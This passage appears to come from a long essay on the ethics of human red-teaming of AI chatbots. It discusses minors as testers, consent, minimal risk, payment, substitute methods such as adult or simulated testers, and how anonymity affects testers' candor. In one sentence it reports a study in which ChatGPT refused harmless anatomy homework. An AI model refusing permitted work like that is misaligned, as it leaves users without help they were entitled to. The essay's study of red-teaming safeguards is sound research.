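The main objection to using minors as red-teamers is that exposure to harmful content is the purpose of the task. In most research with children, researchers try to prevent disturbing experiences, but a red-teamer who never sees a harmful reply has failed. The adults in Kim and colleagues' Korean study were markedly more distressed after 45 minutes of this work. A successful attack may also teach a minor something dangerous, or a way around a safeguard that the minor can use again at home.

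One reply is that teenagers will meet such content anyway, and are safer meeting it under supervision than alone. This is a fair point about mild content but less convincing for severe content, because a teenager who would never have asked a chatbot about self-harm gains nothing from being told to do so under supervision.

### Permission and assent

The US regulation *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) defines assent as a child's active agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. An institutional review board, which is an ethics committee, decides whether the children can assent, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. One parent's permission can be enough for low-risk research and for riskier research that may benefit the child directly. For other research, both parents must normally agree.

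The rules cover research that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. Many universities apply similar standards to all their studies, but a company that invites teenagers to test its own product may not have to consult an ethics committee. Some organisers avoid the problem by admitting only adults, as NIST did in its 2024 exercise.

It is hard to tell parents what they are agreeing to when their child red-teams a chatbot, because its replies, unlike survey questions, cannot be listed in advance. Organisers can reduce this uncertainty by first having adults attack the same system on the same topics, then showing parents how often each kind of harm appeared and how bad the worst replies were.

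Some risk remains even after a reassuring pilot with adults. If adults make 300 attempts and never see a certain kind of harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence bound. At that rate, seventeen teenagers writing ten prompts each would see one or two such replies between them, on average. The number could be higher, since organisers recruit teenagers in the hope that they will write prompts that adults would not.

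Requiring parental permission also affects who takes part. Cha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to appear in studies that require it. A gay teenager might want to test how a chatbot answers questions about coming out, but be unable to ask for permission without coming out to their parents.

US rules let an ethics committee waive parental permission when requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the participants, for example when their parents have neglected or abused them. The researchers must then protect the participants in another way. A waiver would be hard to defend for a distressing red-teaming task, because parents who don't know about the session can't watch for signs of distress afterwards. It is easier to defend for an interview about which chatbot replies would be hurtful.

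Canada relies less on a fixed age. Cavanagh, Adorjan and Ricciardelli, reflecting on a decade of focus groups and interviews about online risks, describe a framework based on the capacity to consent, under which young people can often take part without a parent's permission. This would help teenagers who are not out at home. But capacity depends on understanding the decision, and a 16-year-old who understands an interview may not foresee how it feels to read abuse that a chatbot has written in response to details from their own life.

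An organiser can check teenagers' understanding by asking them to explain in their own words what might appear on the screen and how they would stop. A teenager's confidence is not enough, since one of the adults in the Korean study misjudged their own reaction and a 13-year-old could do so just as easily.

### Is red-teaming a minimal risk?

Much depends on whether the ethics committee considers the risk "minimal". *Children in Research and Component Analysis* (2026), a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, defines minimal risk as a probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests.

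An organiser might argue that testing a chatbot adds no risk for teenagers, since many already use chatbots in their daily lives. Some evidence supports this view. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations between young people and chatbots, and annotators labelled 918 of 3,999 exchanges (23 percent) as unsafe. However, a small group of volunteers, four of them adults, chose which conversations to share. The label also covered fairly mild problems, such as relying too much on a chatbot to interpret a relationship.

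The argument also doesn't account for the fact that red-teaming deliberately raises the probability of a harmful reply. In an invented example, 1 percent of a teenager's ordinary messages get a harmful reply, so the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If the teenager instead makes ten attacks that each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

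An advisory committee's recommendation, published by HHS, interprets minimal risk more strictly, as the risk in the daily lives of normal, healthy children who live in safe environments. On this reading, an organiser can't recruit teenagers who already receive abuse online and then argue that a little more is minimal risk for them.

The organiser can still control how serious the harm is by choosing the topic. A wrong answer about sharks does little damage even if every tester gets one, so a workshop on factual errors could reasonably count as minimal risk. Trying to get a model to encourage self-harm would be more than minimal risk, no matter how good the supervision was.

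Research above minimal risk can go ahead in the US by one of three routes, and red-teaming fits all of them poorly:

- **Direct benefit to the child.** The benefit must justify the risk and compare well with the alternatives. Learning about AI might count as a benefit, but a lesson with harmless examples would teach much the same thing.
- **Knowledge about the child's disorder or condition.** The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*, as it stood in June 2026, allows only a minor increase over minimal risk, and the knowledge must be vitally important for understanding or treating the condition. Being a teenager who uses chatbots is hardly a disorder. Teenagers with an eating disorder might qualify to test advice about eating, but a harmful reply could hurt them more than anyone else.
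- **A serious problem affecting children's health or welfare.** This route requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to consult experts and allow public comment, which is impractical for most red-teaming exercises.

An organiser who follows these rules will therefore usually have to keep minors' attacks within minimal risk. Minors can take other roles in work on more dangerous subjects.

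### Withdrawal, payment and privacy from parents

Participants must be able to stop. Solyst and colleagues let teenagers skip any question or activity, or leave the study altogether. In *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (2026), parents and teenagers considered how to respond to unwanted sexual advances online, and any of them could withdraw without giving a reason, even after the study had ended.

If a tester withdraws late from a red-teaming study, the researchers can delete the transcript from their files, but the tester has already read it and the AI company may have kept a copy. A way to pause early, such as a button that hides the reply at once, is therefore more useful. Teenagers working in a group may not want to be the only one who stops, so the organiser could offer everyone a harmless alternative task and let them switch without explaining why.

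Payment should recognise the work without tempting a teenager to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Solyst and colleagues paid $10 an hour, a rate that their ethics board considered too low to be coercive. *YouthSafe* gave a $15 gift card for a session. In *Toward Trauma-Informed Research Practices with Youth in HCI* (Razi, Seberger and colleagues, 2024), participants aged 13 to 21 received $50 for reviewing their own private Instagram messages and flagging unsafe ones, and $20 for a later interview. Eight of the 30 people interviewed named the payment as a reason for taking part, and one said they had no job and needed the money.

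The way an organiser pays testers matters as much as the amount. The public contests described earlier rewarded each successful attack. With minors, this would pay a teenager to continue after they had started to feel upset. A flat fee that the tester keeps even if they stop early avoids this problem.

Teenagers also need some privacy from the parents who gave permission. For *Conducting Risky Research with Teens*, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues asked 20 people aged 12 to 18 to help design studies of online risk, and interviewed 13 of their parents. The teenagers wanted to share their experiences for the good of society but were afraid of getting into trouble, and they thought a trusting relationship with the researcher would help. In *Towards Conducting Responsible Research with Teens and Parents regarding Online Risks*, Agha, Chatlani and colleagues asked ten undergraduates a similar question.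 The undergraduates felt that teenagers should have as much control as possible over what researchers share with parents.

A red-teaming prompt can reveal as much about a teenager as an interview answer. A girl who tests a chatbot's advice on secret dieting may be drawing on her own life, a friend's, or a film. If she uses her own account, the chat may stay in her history, and if the account is linked to her parents' accounts, they could receive an alert about what was only a test. Organisers can prevent both by supplying research accounts. Parents and teenagers should also agree before the session on what the parents will be told. This could include the topics and any safety concerns, but not the transcripts. Anonymous participation would offer more privacy but make it harder to help a tester in trouble.

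### Age limits, disclosures and illegal material

Providers set their own age limits. OpenAI's teen mode for ChatGPT is for users aged 13 to 17, and Solyst and colleagues excluded children under 13 because that was the minimum age for the systems they tested. An ethics committee's approval doesn't override a provider's terms, which may also forbid attempts to get around safeguards. The organiser should therefore ask the provider for written permission.

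Teenagers shouldn't register as adults to access more of a system, because this would usually break the provider's terms and could leave them without safeguards for minors. OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate age from the way people use it. But when the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers used accounts registered to adults and said they were 13, the accounts never switched to the teen version.

A tester may also disclose abuse. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog advises researchers who study child abuse that they will probably have a legal duty to report suspected cases. Razi and colleagues told participants in advance that the researchers had to report suspected abuse and imminent danger. They also obtained a Certificate of Confidentiality, a US protection that helps researchers refuse demands for identifiable data in legal proceedings.

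Telling teenagers about the duty to report can discourage them from asking for help. One child-safety professional whom Cha and colleagues interviewed thought a chatbot would probably terrify a child by saying that school staff have to report abuse. Leaving out the warning would be worse, since a teenager could then disclose something without knowing that the researcher must report it. Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues' participants suggested a more helpful way to present the duty, with the researcher as a link between the teenager and counsellors, parents or the police.

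In red-teaming, the researcher may not be able to tell whether a message is a disclosure. A tester who types "my stepfather hits me" may be inventing a scenario or describing something that really happened. The organiser could make this clearer by giving testers fictional characters to play, with their own names and histories. An adult should still speak privately with any tester whose messages cause concern, because people sometimes use fiction to talk about real experiences.

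Organisers can't ask testers of any age to find out whether a system will produce sexual material involving children. Producing or knowingly possessing sexual images of real children is a serious crime in the US and most other countries, even with a good motive or a parent's permission. Laws on AI-generated images and written material vary between countries.

In a related field, Razi and colleagues told participants how to delete any nude images of minors before uploading their messages, and told research assistants to report any that remained. A red-teaming organiser also needs a plan in case a system produces such material unprompted. Testers should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and call the adult in charge, who should already know whom to notify.

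### Safeguards in studies with young people

Few published studies have had minors red-team AI systems. Solyst and colleagues cite an earlier project in which adolescents tested AI systems that their classmates had built. This is safer because such systems usually do much less than a commercial chatbot. The other studies in the table show how researchers have handled sensitive subjects with participants of similar ages, though they did not involve red-teaming.

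| Study | Task for young people | Consent steps | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solyst and colleagues | Break image and search tools | Parental consent and assent | No personal or school-inappropriate prompts; freedom to skip any activity; no recording of the whole session |
| *YouthSafe* | Share past chatbot conversations | Parent's oral consent, then written confirmation, then the teenager's assent | Choice of what to share; private sessions; removal of identifying details |
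| Razi and colleagues | Flag unsafe messages they had received or sent | Parental consent and assent for under-18s | Helplines; warnings about reporting; secure storage |
| *From Vulnerable to Resilient* | Respond to mild scenarios of unwanted advances | Meeting with parent and teenager, then assent | Withdrawal at any time; questions about comfort; contacts for complaints |

Solyst and colleagues' limits on prompts are the most directly useful for red-teaming, but banning prompts that would be inappropriate at school excludes many subjects that teenagers discuss with chatbots in private. The ban also applies only to prompts. The researchers expected that some replies might be inappropriate anyway, and let participants note these on their worksheets.

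How a session feels depends on its design. In the open rounds, the teenagers laughed, talked and followed their curiosity. When they looked for bias individually with the comparison tool, they most often reported surprise and disgust. Solyst and colleagues did not measure distress with a questionnaire, so the study doesn't show whether the disgust lasted or bothered anyone.

When Razi and colleagues asked more directly, 13 of the 22 participants who had reviewed their messages described discomfort, and five were upset. One asked the interviewer not to show her the flagged conversations again. Even so, participants said they were glad to have taken part, and many had become more careful online. The researchers also interviewed eight people who had dropped out, most of them because of technical problems and none because of distress.

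This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to red-teaming. Participants reread messages they had already seen, and some said that this helped them make sense of what had happened. A red-teamer produces new harmful content, sometimes about themselves, and may feel responsible for it. Razi and colleagues' sample also included people up to age 21, so the results don't show how the youngest participants fared.

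### Substitutes for young testers

The main alternatives to exposing minors are having adults pose as teenagers, simulating teenagers with software, asking child-safety professionals to judge chatbot replies, and studying conversations that young people have already had.

Adults can test the most dangerous subjects on a real product by posing as teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its teen mode in August 2026. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, it failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that warranted it. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes testers from the same project who posed as 13-year-olds and discussed self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an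 hour without triggering an alert to the linked parent.

The project also shows how a false identity can affect the result. The institute's testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, but did on accounts with several weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. A real teenager's account would often have a longer history than a tester's new one, so testing only new accounts could underestimate how often parents get a warning. Those tests would still be accurate for a teenager who signs up during a crisis.

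Companies use this method too. Meta's contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to test rival chatbots (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Adult testers choose what to ask and how to ask it, and they may write more clearly than a distressed 13-year-old, who might hint at a problem, change the subject, and come back to it two days later.

Having an AI model write the test messages spares even adults discomfort in the early stages. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had a model write messages for different age groups and a program revise them up to 15 times to elicit an inappropriate reply. Adults entered selected messages into ChatGPT through a child's account and watched the parent's inbox for alerts. Messages about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered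 alerts, while those about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware never did. ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions, including homework about anatomy.

A simulation is easy to repeat whenever a company changes its product, but nobody knows how closely its messages resemble a child's. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare theirs with real children's conversations or ask child development specialists to review them, and that real children might misspell words, repeat themselves or appeal to emotion. Testing with a simulated child may therefore miss faults that real children would trigger, and find some that they never would.

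Child-safety professionals are better able to recognise a harmful reply. Cha and colleagues showed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners pairs of chatbot replies to messages from fictional young people in trouble. In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One chatbot just suggested gifts, and the practitioners were alarmed that it had ignored the age difference. A filter for forbidden words would probably have passed this reply.

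The practitioners also objected to some replies that safety tests would count as correct. They said a flat refusal could teach an isolated child that asking for help is pointless. One practitioner thought that a teenager who doesn't see a relationship as abusive wouldn't call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name. Judgements like these come from years of watching how young people respond to advice, and most teenagers and engineers couldn't make them.

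But the professionals only judged replies. An AI agent had drafted the young people's messages from descriptions of real cases, and each conversation stopped after one reply. The study therefore supports the recognition claim for these professionals but doesn't show which situations teenagers would bring to a chatbot. The professionals also sometimes disagreed, for example about how specific a chatbot's advice should be.

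Existing conversations contain young people's own words, which the other substitutes lack. In *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 344 chat logs from 11 young people, along with 30,305 Reddit posts and comments and 153 reports of AI incidents. They identified 84 types of risk. One theme, chatbots exploiting a young person's developmental vulnerability, appeared only in the chat logs, so someone relying on news reports and public complaints would have missed it.

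*YouthSafe* used the same 344 conversations to test software that detects harmful exchanges, and added seven types of risk to the list. Existing filters scored between 0.09 and 0.73 on a measure that combines the share of risky exchanges a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are right, where 1 is perfect. A filter that the researchers trained on similar material scored 0.88. That training partly explains its advantage, but the existing filters' low scores suggest that general-purpose filters overlook many risks to young users.

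A researcher studying old conversations can't follow up on a chatbot's worrying reply to see what it would have said next, and the company may have replaced the model since. The logs also contain only what people were willing to share. The real conversations in *YouthSafe* covered 66 of its 91 types of risk, so the researchers generated artificial ones for the other 25, which brought back the problem of realistic wording.

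The substitutes work better together. Teenagers could share old conversations, adults could continue them on a current system, and professionals could judge the replies. The teenagers could then say whether the adults' messages sounded right and which mild replies they would have found hurtful. This would keep the teenagers away from the worst content. However, they couldn't respond to the system themselves, so the testing would miss follow-up questions that nobody else would think to ask.

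### Which tasks suit which ages

The scheme below combines elements of the rules and studies discussed above, but it does not appear as a whole in any of them. It treats choosing situations, making attacks and judging replies as separate roles, because a minor may be ready for one but not another.

| Age | Attacks they could make | Other roles | Work to leave to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | None on a live chatbot | Comment on harmless or mildly wrong replies that an adult has chosen | All attacks |
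| 13–15 | Factual errors, poor homework help, mild stereotypes in pictures | Suggest everyday situations; correct adults' imitation of teenage language | Insults about the tester's own group; health crises; sexual content; violence |
| 16–17 | The same, plus misleading everyday advice, privacy, and chatbots that act too much like a friend | Help define harms and rank their severity; judge edited replies on harder subjects | Self-harm, eating disorders, abuse, sexual content, dangerous instructions |
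| 18 and over | Harder subjects, with the protections for adults described earlier | Any role they are trained for | Not applicable |

The ban on eliciting sexual material involving children applies in every row. Every role for minors would need parental permission or a lawful alternative, the minor's assent, and an adult nearby who can stop the session.

The age of 13 matches the age limits on the systems that Solyst and colleagues tested. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that 11-year-olds could recognise and discuss bias in AI, so younger children can still contribute. There is less evidence for the division at 16, which assumes that older teenagers are generally better at judging when to stop. But the US rules rightly require ethics committees to consider maturity and psychological state as well as age. A 17-year-old who has recently been in crisis may need a milder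 task than a confident 14-year-old.

Prejudice against the tester's own group is the hardest subject to place in the scheme. Several teenagers in Solyst and colleagues' workshops chose to investigate race or gender, and forbidding this would stop them from testing something they know and care about. But noticing that pictures of "a genius" always show a man is different from spending 45 minutes persuading a chatbot to insult girls. The scheme would allow a 14-year-old to do the first. A 17-year-old could describe the insults that girls hear at school and judge an edited selection of the chatbot's replies, while an adult wrote the attacks.

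An organiser could start with the mildest tasks and measure distress before the session, immediately afterwards and a week later, both in the red-teamers and in a similar group taking an ordinary AI lesson. If the red-teamers were no more upset than the other group, an ethics committee would have better grounds for allowing a slightly harder topic next time.

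## Anonymity and candor

Privacy and protection conflict for adult red-teamers too, though less sharply than for teenagers. People may draw more on their own lives in their attacks if they are anonymous, but then the organiser can't call the next day to ask how they feel. Whether anonymity is worth losing that follow-up depends on how much more candid it makes people and on whom they want to hide from.

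### Anonymous to whom?

Testers are anonymous to the organisers when the organisers can't connect a transcript with a person. This is hard to arrange because organisers usually want to screen, pay and contact their testers. Testers can be anonymous to one another even if the organisers know everyone's name, for example when attacks are posted in a shared channel that doesn't show the author. Anonymity to the public depends on what the organisers publish. They can leave every name out of a dataset of prompts even if the testers met in person.

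Under confidentiality, the organisers know who wrote each transcript and promise not to tell, so the protection lasts only as long as they keep their word and their files secure. Under pseudonymity, a tester uses the same invented name throughout, as many contestants did in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. Others can then credit all of the tester's attacks to one author, but a single revealing prompt can expose who wrote them all.

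Testers may also forget that the company running the chatbot can keep logs linked to an account or a payment card. If that company sponsors the exercise, deleting names from the final report doesn't make testers anonymous to it.

People care about some audiences more than others. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) cites research in which people considered computer and paper questionnaires equally anonymous but thought the computer more private, in that people who mattered to them were less likely to see the answers. A student who tests an AI for prejudice against her own university may likewise worry more about a classmate at the next desk than about a researcher she will never meet again.

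### Private experience and embarrassing findings

Red-teaming calls for two kinds of candor: putting private or shameful experiences into attacks, as the Korean testers did, and reporting findings that embarrass the sponsor. A tester who hopes for more work may leave out the model's worst reply or give it a low severity rating. Such a tester needs to be anonymous to the sponsor, and anonymity only among fellow testers would do little good.

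Anonymity may help an embarrassing report reach the sponsor, but it can't make the sponsor publish it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the paper on Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, acknowledges that most organisations that red-team have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", and that the data may reveal embarrassing details about an institution's system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests a more defensible motive for withholding results, since published attacks could give other attackers ideas. According to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), non-disclosure agreements often hide red-teaming from outsiders. A tester who has signed one takes a legal risk by speaking out, even under a false name.

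*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red-teaming borrow from cybersecurity, where the two sides agree in advance on timelines for disclosure and repair, and good-faith testers have legal protection. Such terms may protect testers who report embarrassing findings better than anonymity does, because they still apply when the sponsor knows the testers' names. They could be hard to combine with full anonymity, since testers would probably have to prove their identity to claim the legal protection.

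### Anonymity and disclosure in surveys

No published experiment appears to have varied anonymity among red-teamers or AI auditors and compared what they found. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* said in 2024 that few studies, if any, had investigated red-teaming itself. The closest evidence comes from people who filled in questionnaires or proposed ideas in groups, so it applies to red-teaming only indirectly.

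*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon et al., 2012) reports a survey of 611 British military personnel in Iraq in early 2009. The researchers alternately handed out an anonymous questionnaire and one that asked for the person's name, service number and address. Everyone received the same assurance that commanders would not see individual answers, so the study compared anonymity with confidentiality.

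Of those who answered anonymously, 4.8 percent had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.7 percent of those who gave their names. The odds were about three times as high, but there were only 20 cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.6. The rates of common mental disorders were 22.9 and 18.1 percent, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Fear and colleagues speculate that military personnel see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness than common mental disorders.

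The questionnaire also included criticisms of superiors. Anonymous respondents were twice as likely to agree that leaders discourage the use of mental health services (9.3 against 4.6 percent), but they were not significantly more likely to say that their leaders would blame them or treat them differently. Only three of the 11 statements about stigma and barriers to care showed a significant difference, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

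A randomised trial with three levels of privacy found no such pattern. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) mailed surveys about combat, sexual abuse and other sensitive subjects to 324 male US veterans of the Gulf War era. Some surveys had an identifying code on the front. Others had the code only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the survey on arrival. The rest came with an unmarked return envelope and a coded postcard to mail separately.

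Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6 to 33.3 percent across the three conditions. The highest figure came from the envelope condition, although the most private condition should have produced it if privacy simply made people more honest. Each condition had only about 65 respondents, so a few people could have shifted the percentages considerably. Privacy also did not significantly affect how many veterans replied, whereas paying $20 instead of $10 raised the response rate from 53 to 68 percent.

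Murdoch and colleagues point out that privacy can change who answers as well as how honestly they answer. An anonymous call for red-teamers might attract more people with painful experiences of discrimination without making any individual more candid. This would distort a survey's estimate of how common such experiences are, but it could be welcome in red-teaming, where the organiser wants to find faults.

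Gnambs and Kaspar combined 48 samples with about 125,000 participants to see whether people admit to more on a computer than on paper. Because all the surveys were anonymous, the analysis tests whether the greater privacy that people seem to feel at a computer makes them more candid, not whether anonymity itself does.

| Type of behaviour or setting | Odds ratio, computer against paper |
|---|---|
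| All sensitive behaviours | 1.19 |
| Sexual behaviour | 1.29 |
| Substance use | 1.17 |
| Delinquency | 1.14 (not significant) |
| Victimisation, including suicide attempts | 1.07 (not significant) |
| US samples, answering alone | 1.61 |
| US samples, answering in a group | 1.18 |

If 10 percent of people admit to something on paper, an odds ratio of 1.19 means that about 12 percent would admit to it on a computer. The effect was larger for more sensitive behaviours and shrank when other people were taking the survey nearby. Gnambs and Kaspar left out surveys that identified respondents because earlier research had found that computers increased disclosure only in anonymous surveys. The weak result for victimisation is the most relevant to affected users, because their painful memories are usually of what others did to them.

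Evidence is also mixed on whether people give less flattering accounts of themselves when they answer anonymously or online. In the randomised experiment *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, they did so in both cases. But *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, which pooled many comparisons of computer and paper questionnaires, found an overall difference of just 0.01. This casts more doubt on the benefit of answering online than on that of anonymity.

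People who admit more do not always report more accurately. Gnambs and Kaspar describe studies in which the extra admissions agreed better with university records or drug tests. But they also describe work by Lelkes and colleagues in which anonymous people reported more undesirable behaviour but were less accurate, perhaps because they felt less accountable. Unlike most surveys, red-teaming produces a transcript, so anyone can check what the chatbot wrote. Carelessness would do more damage to what testers report about themselves, such as their background or how much a reply upset them.

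### Anonymity in idea-generating groups

From the 1980s, organisations used software called group decision support systems to improve meetings. Participants typed ideas and comments for the others to read, often anonymously. Designers hoped that people would speak more freely if they didn't fear their colleagues' reactions.

Postmes and Lea's *Social processes and group decision making* combined 12 experiments on anonymity in these systems, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. In the table, a correlation of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.5 is a large one.

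| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of original solutions | 10 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Total number of statements | 9 | 0.17 |
| Number of critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 |
| Quality of the decision | 8 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Members' rating of effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 |

Anonymous groups therefore wrote slightly more and criticised much more, but didn't reach better decisions. Anonymity went with more criticism in all four comparisons where members could see one another, but results were mixed in the three where they couldn't. (One passage in the paper swaps the two sets of studies, but its table and conclusion agree.) Jessup and Tansik, in *Decision Making in an Automated Environment*, varied both anonymity and whether members sat together, using 20 groups of four. Postmes and Lea report that anonymous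 members were more critical than named ones when they sat together and less critical when they were apart. Anonymity might therefore not make online red-teamers bolder, since they mostly work apart. Participants in these experiments were also criticising colleagues' ideas, whereas a red-teamer attacks a machine that can't take offence.

For red-teaming, the range of ideas matters more than the number. Jessup, Connolly and Galegher's *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* found that anonymous group members made more comments and were more probing, but were also more likely to embellish ideas others had proposed. Red-teamers who did the same would explore one fault in more depth without necessarily finding another.

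*Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* measured the number and rarity of the solutions groups proposed. In some groups, a member secretly working for the researchers typed supportive comments, and in others critical ones. Anonymous groups with the critic produced the largest number of original solutions, but the average rarity of a solution was the same in every condition. A longer list can still contain more rare ideas. If one idea in ten is rare, a list of 30 has three rare ideas and a list of 20 has two. But all three could concern the same subject, so these results don't show that anonymity widened the range of ideas.

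Anonymity could even narrow the range of attacks. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) combined 13 journal articles and found that anonymous people conformed slightly more to their group's norms, with an average effect of 0.16. When people could not see one another, the effect was 0.33. The usual explanation is that people who can't tell others apart think of themselves more as members of the group. If the first posts in a red-teaming channel are all role-play attacks, anonymous testers may be quicker to copy them. As with worked examples, letting testers write their own attacks first would reduce this risk.

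The evidence on pseudonyms is thinner. *Experiments in group decision making, 3* (Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson, 1989) compared computer conferences under pen names and real names, and cautiously concluded that forms of anonymity appeared helpful. One experiment in Postmes and Lea's analysis labelled some groups' contributions with only a terminal number, a bare kind of pseudonym, and left others unlabelled. The unlabelled groups' advantage in number of solutions was the largest in the analysis. Perhaps people hold back whenever readers can tell that two comments have the same author, even if nobody knows who that author is. But the result was nearly an outlier, so it is a weak reason to avoid pseudonyms.

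### Does playing a role protect the tester?

Anonymity may add less candor to red-teaming than to a survey, because the task already obscures which prompts reflect a tester's own views or experiences. A survey respondent who ticks "yes" beside a question on drug use reveals something about themselves, whereas a red-teamer who asks a chatbot to play a snobbish employer hasn't revealed any snobbery, because the organiser asked for hostile prompts. Testers can also attribute their own experiences to a fictional character, and readers won't know which details are true.

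The cover is incomplete, however. A page of slurs looks bad to anyone who finds it without the instructions that prompted it, and a log can still exist after everyone has forgotten why the tester wrote it. An attack based on a real humiliation may also contain details that friends would recognise. Testers who know these risks may choose blander scenes.

Video recording probably discourages candor further, because it ties a face to the words. Yet testers in the video-recorded Korean sessions drew on painful memories, so this kind of candor evidently doesn't require anonymity. But what they held back is unknown, and anyone who found recording intolerable presumably didn't apply.

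Testers' candor may depend heavily on who they believe is observing them. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people's answers changed with whether they thought a person was observing them, regardless of whether anyone was. An organiser could therefore gain some candor by explaining exactly who will read the transcripts and when. It would be wrong to promise that only software will read them if a researcher planned to look later.

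### The costs of not knowing who testers are

Fear and colleagues' figures show the conflict between candor and care. If the anonymous rate of 4.8 percent was true of everyone, about 14 of the 296 people who gave their names would have had probable PTSD, but only five reported symptoms that severe. A doctor using the named forms could have contacted those five but would have missed about nine others. Anonymous forms would have given the doctor a better idea of how many people were ill, but no way to contact any of them.

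The researchers had told all participants that they would not refer anyone for care, so giving a name did not bring help either. Knowing who testers are protects them only if someone reads the transcripts promptly and has a plan for responding. During a live session, a facilitator can message even an anonymous tester, pause the task and offer a helpline number. Once that tester logs off, the organiser can't send help or find out whether a message suggesting suicide plans or a violent partner was fiction. Full anonymity is least suitable for minors, since the adults in charge may have a legal duty to report abuse.

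Anonymity also makes it harder to know whether testers belong to the group they claim to represent. If a share *q* of the self-described members are outsiders, the observed difference between members and outsiders shrinks to (1 − *q*) times its true size. If a third of the members who rated hate speech in the STAR study had been impostors, the observed gap of 9 percentage points would have implied a true gap of 13.5. Detecting a gap that impostors have reduced by a third takes about 2.25 times as many ratings. Impostors are more likely if people are paid for being members.

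One person may also open several accounts. Murdoch and colleagues warn that some people may return an anonymous survey twice and be counted twice. In red-teaming, duplicates can make a search look more complete than it is. Suppose four harms each come from one tester (*f₁* = 4) and two harms each come from two (*f₂* = 2). The formula *f₁*²/(2*f₂*) then estimates that four more harms remain unseen. If someone who found two of the four single-tester harms reports them again from a second account, *f₁* falls to two, *f₂* rises to four, and the estimate drops to 0.5, which might lead the organiser to stop testing too early.

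Anonymity also complicates payment and credit. A bank transfer usually identifies the recipient, while a gift code that anyone can redeem encourages people to open multiple accounts. Testers who want their real names on a publication can't stay anonymous to the public, but they can be credited under a pseudonym and decide later whether to claim it.

Finally, researchers can't follow anonymous people over time. Fear and colleagues give this as a main reason for using named but confidential surveys. This limit matters for participatory red-teaming because researchers must link each tester's scores from different weeks to measure how long distress lasts.

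### Separating names from transcripts

Organisers can adapt the methods that Murdoch and colleagues compared. They can replace the coded envelope with a login that staff delete from each transcript when it arrives. This prevents duplicates, but testers must trust the staff to delete it. They can replace the separate postcard with a completion code, which a tester sends to a payment office while the transcript goes to the researchers without a name. Nobody can then link the two, although a tester could claim the money without submitting useful work.

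Murdoch and colleagues also recorded veterans' backgrounds without recording their identities, by printing a short code on each survey. The code covered broad facts, such as age over 50, branch of service and receipt of benefits, so many thousands of veterans could share the same one. A red-teaming organiser could check group membership at recruitment and then give every eligible tester in the group the same code. This works best with large groups and few facts. Five yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations, enough to single out many members of a 20-person team.

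If only a third party knows who the testers are, a project can preserve more of both privacy and care. For example, a university office could recruit testers, check their eligibility and give each a random login. The developer would see each transcript with its login but not the tester's name, and the office would not see the transcripts. The office could pay testers, refuse second accounts and send out questionnaires a month later. If a moderator saw signs of danger, they would give the login to the office, which would contact the tester.

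Under this arrangement, the developer sees only pseudonyms, but the office knows the testers' names and keeps them confidential, so organisers shouldn't advertise it as anonymity. Testers need to know in advance what would lead the office to contact them or reveal their names, and someone has to be on duty while they work. A small charity that serves the affected group may understand its members best, but if it acts as the third party, a tester might want to hide a shameful story from its staff. The third party could also keep a dated copy of each report that embarrasses the developer and publish it after an agreed period for repairs.

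Removing names is not enough if the transcripts will be published. A prompt that mentions a 20-year-old private tutor, a district and a particular insult could identify its author to many acquaintances. *Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026) describes having a red team try to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous research data before its release. This takes considerable time and doesn't remove all risk, and it means someone deliberately tries to uncover participants' identities. The paper therefore recommends at least telling participants about the procedure and asking for their consent, and suggests involving them more directly in decisions about anonymisation. Red-teamers could, for instance, review their own transcripts and change any detail that a friend, colleague or relative would recognise.
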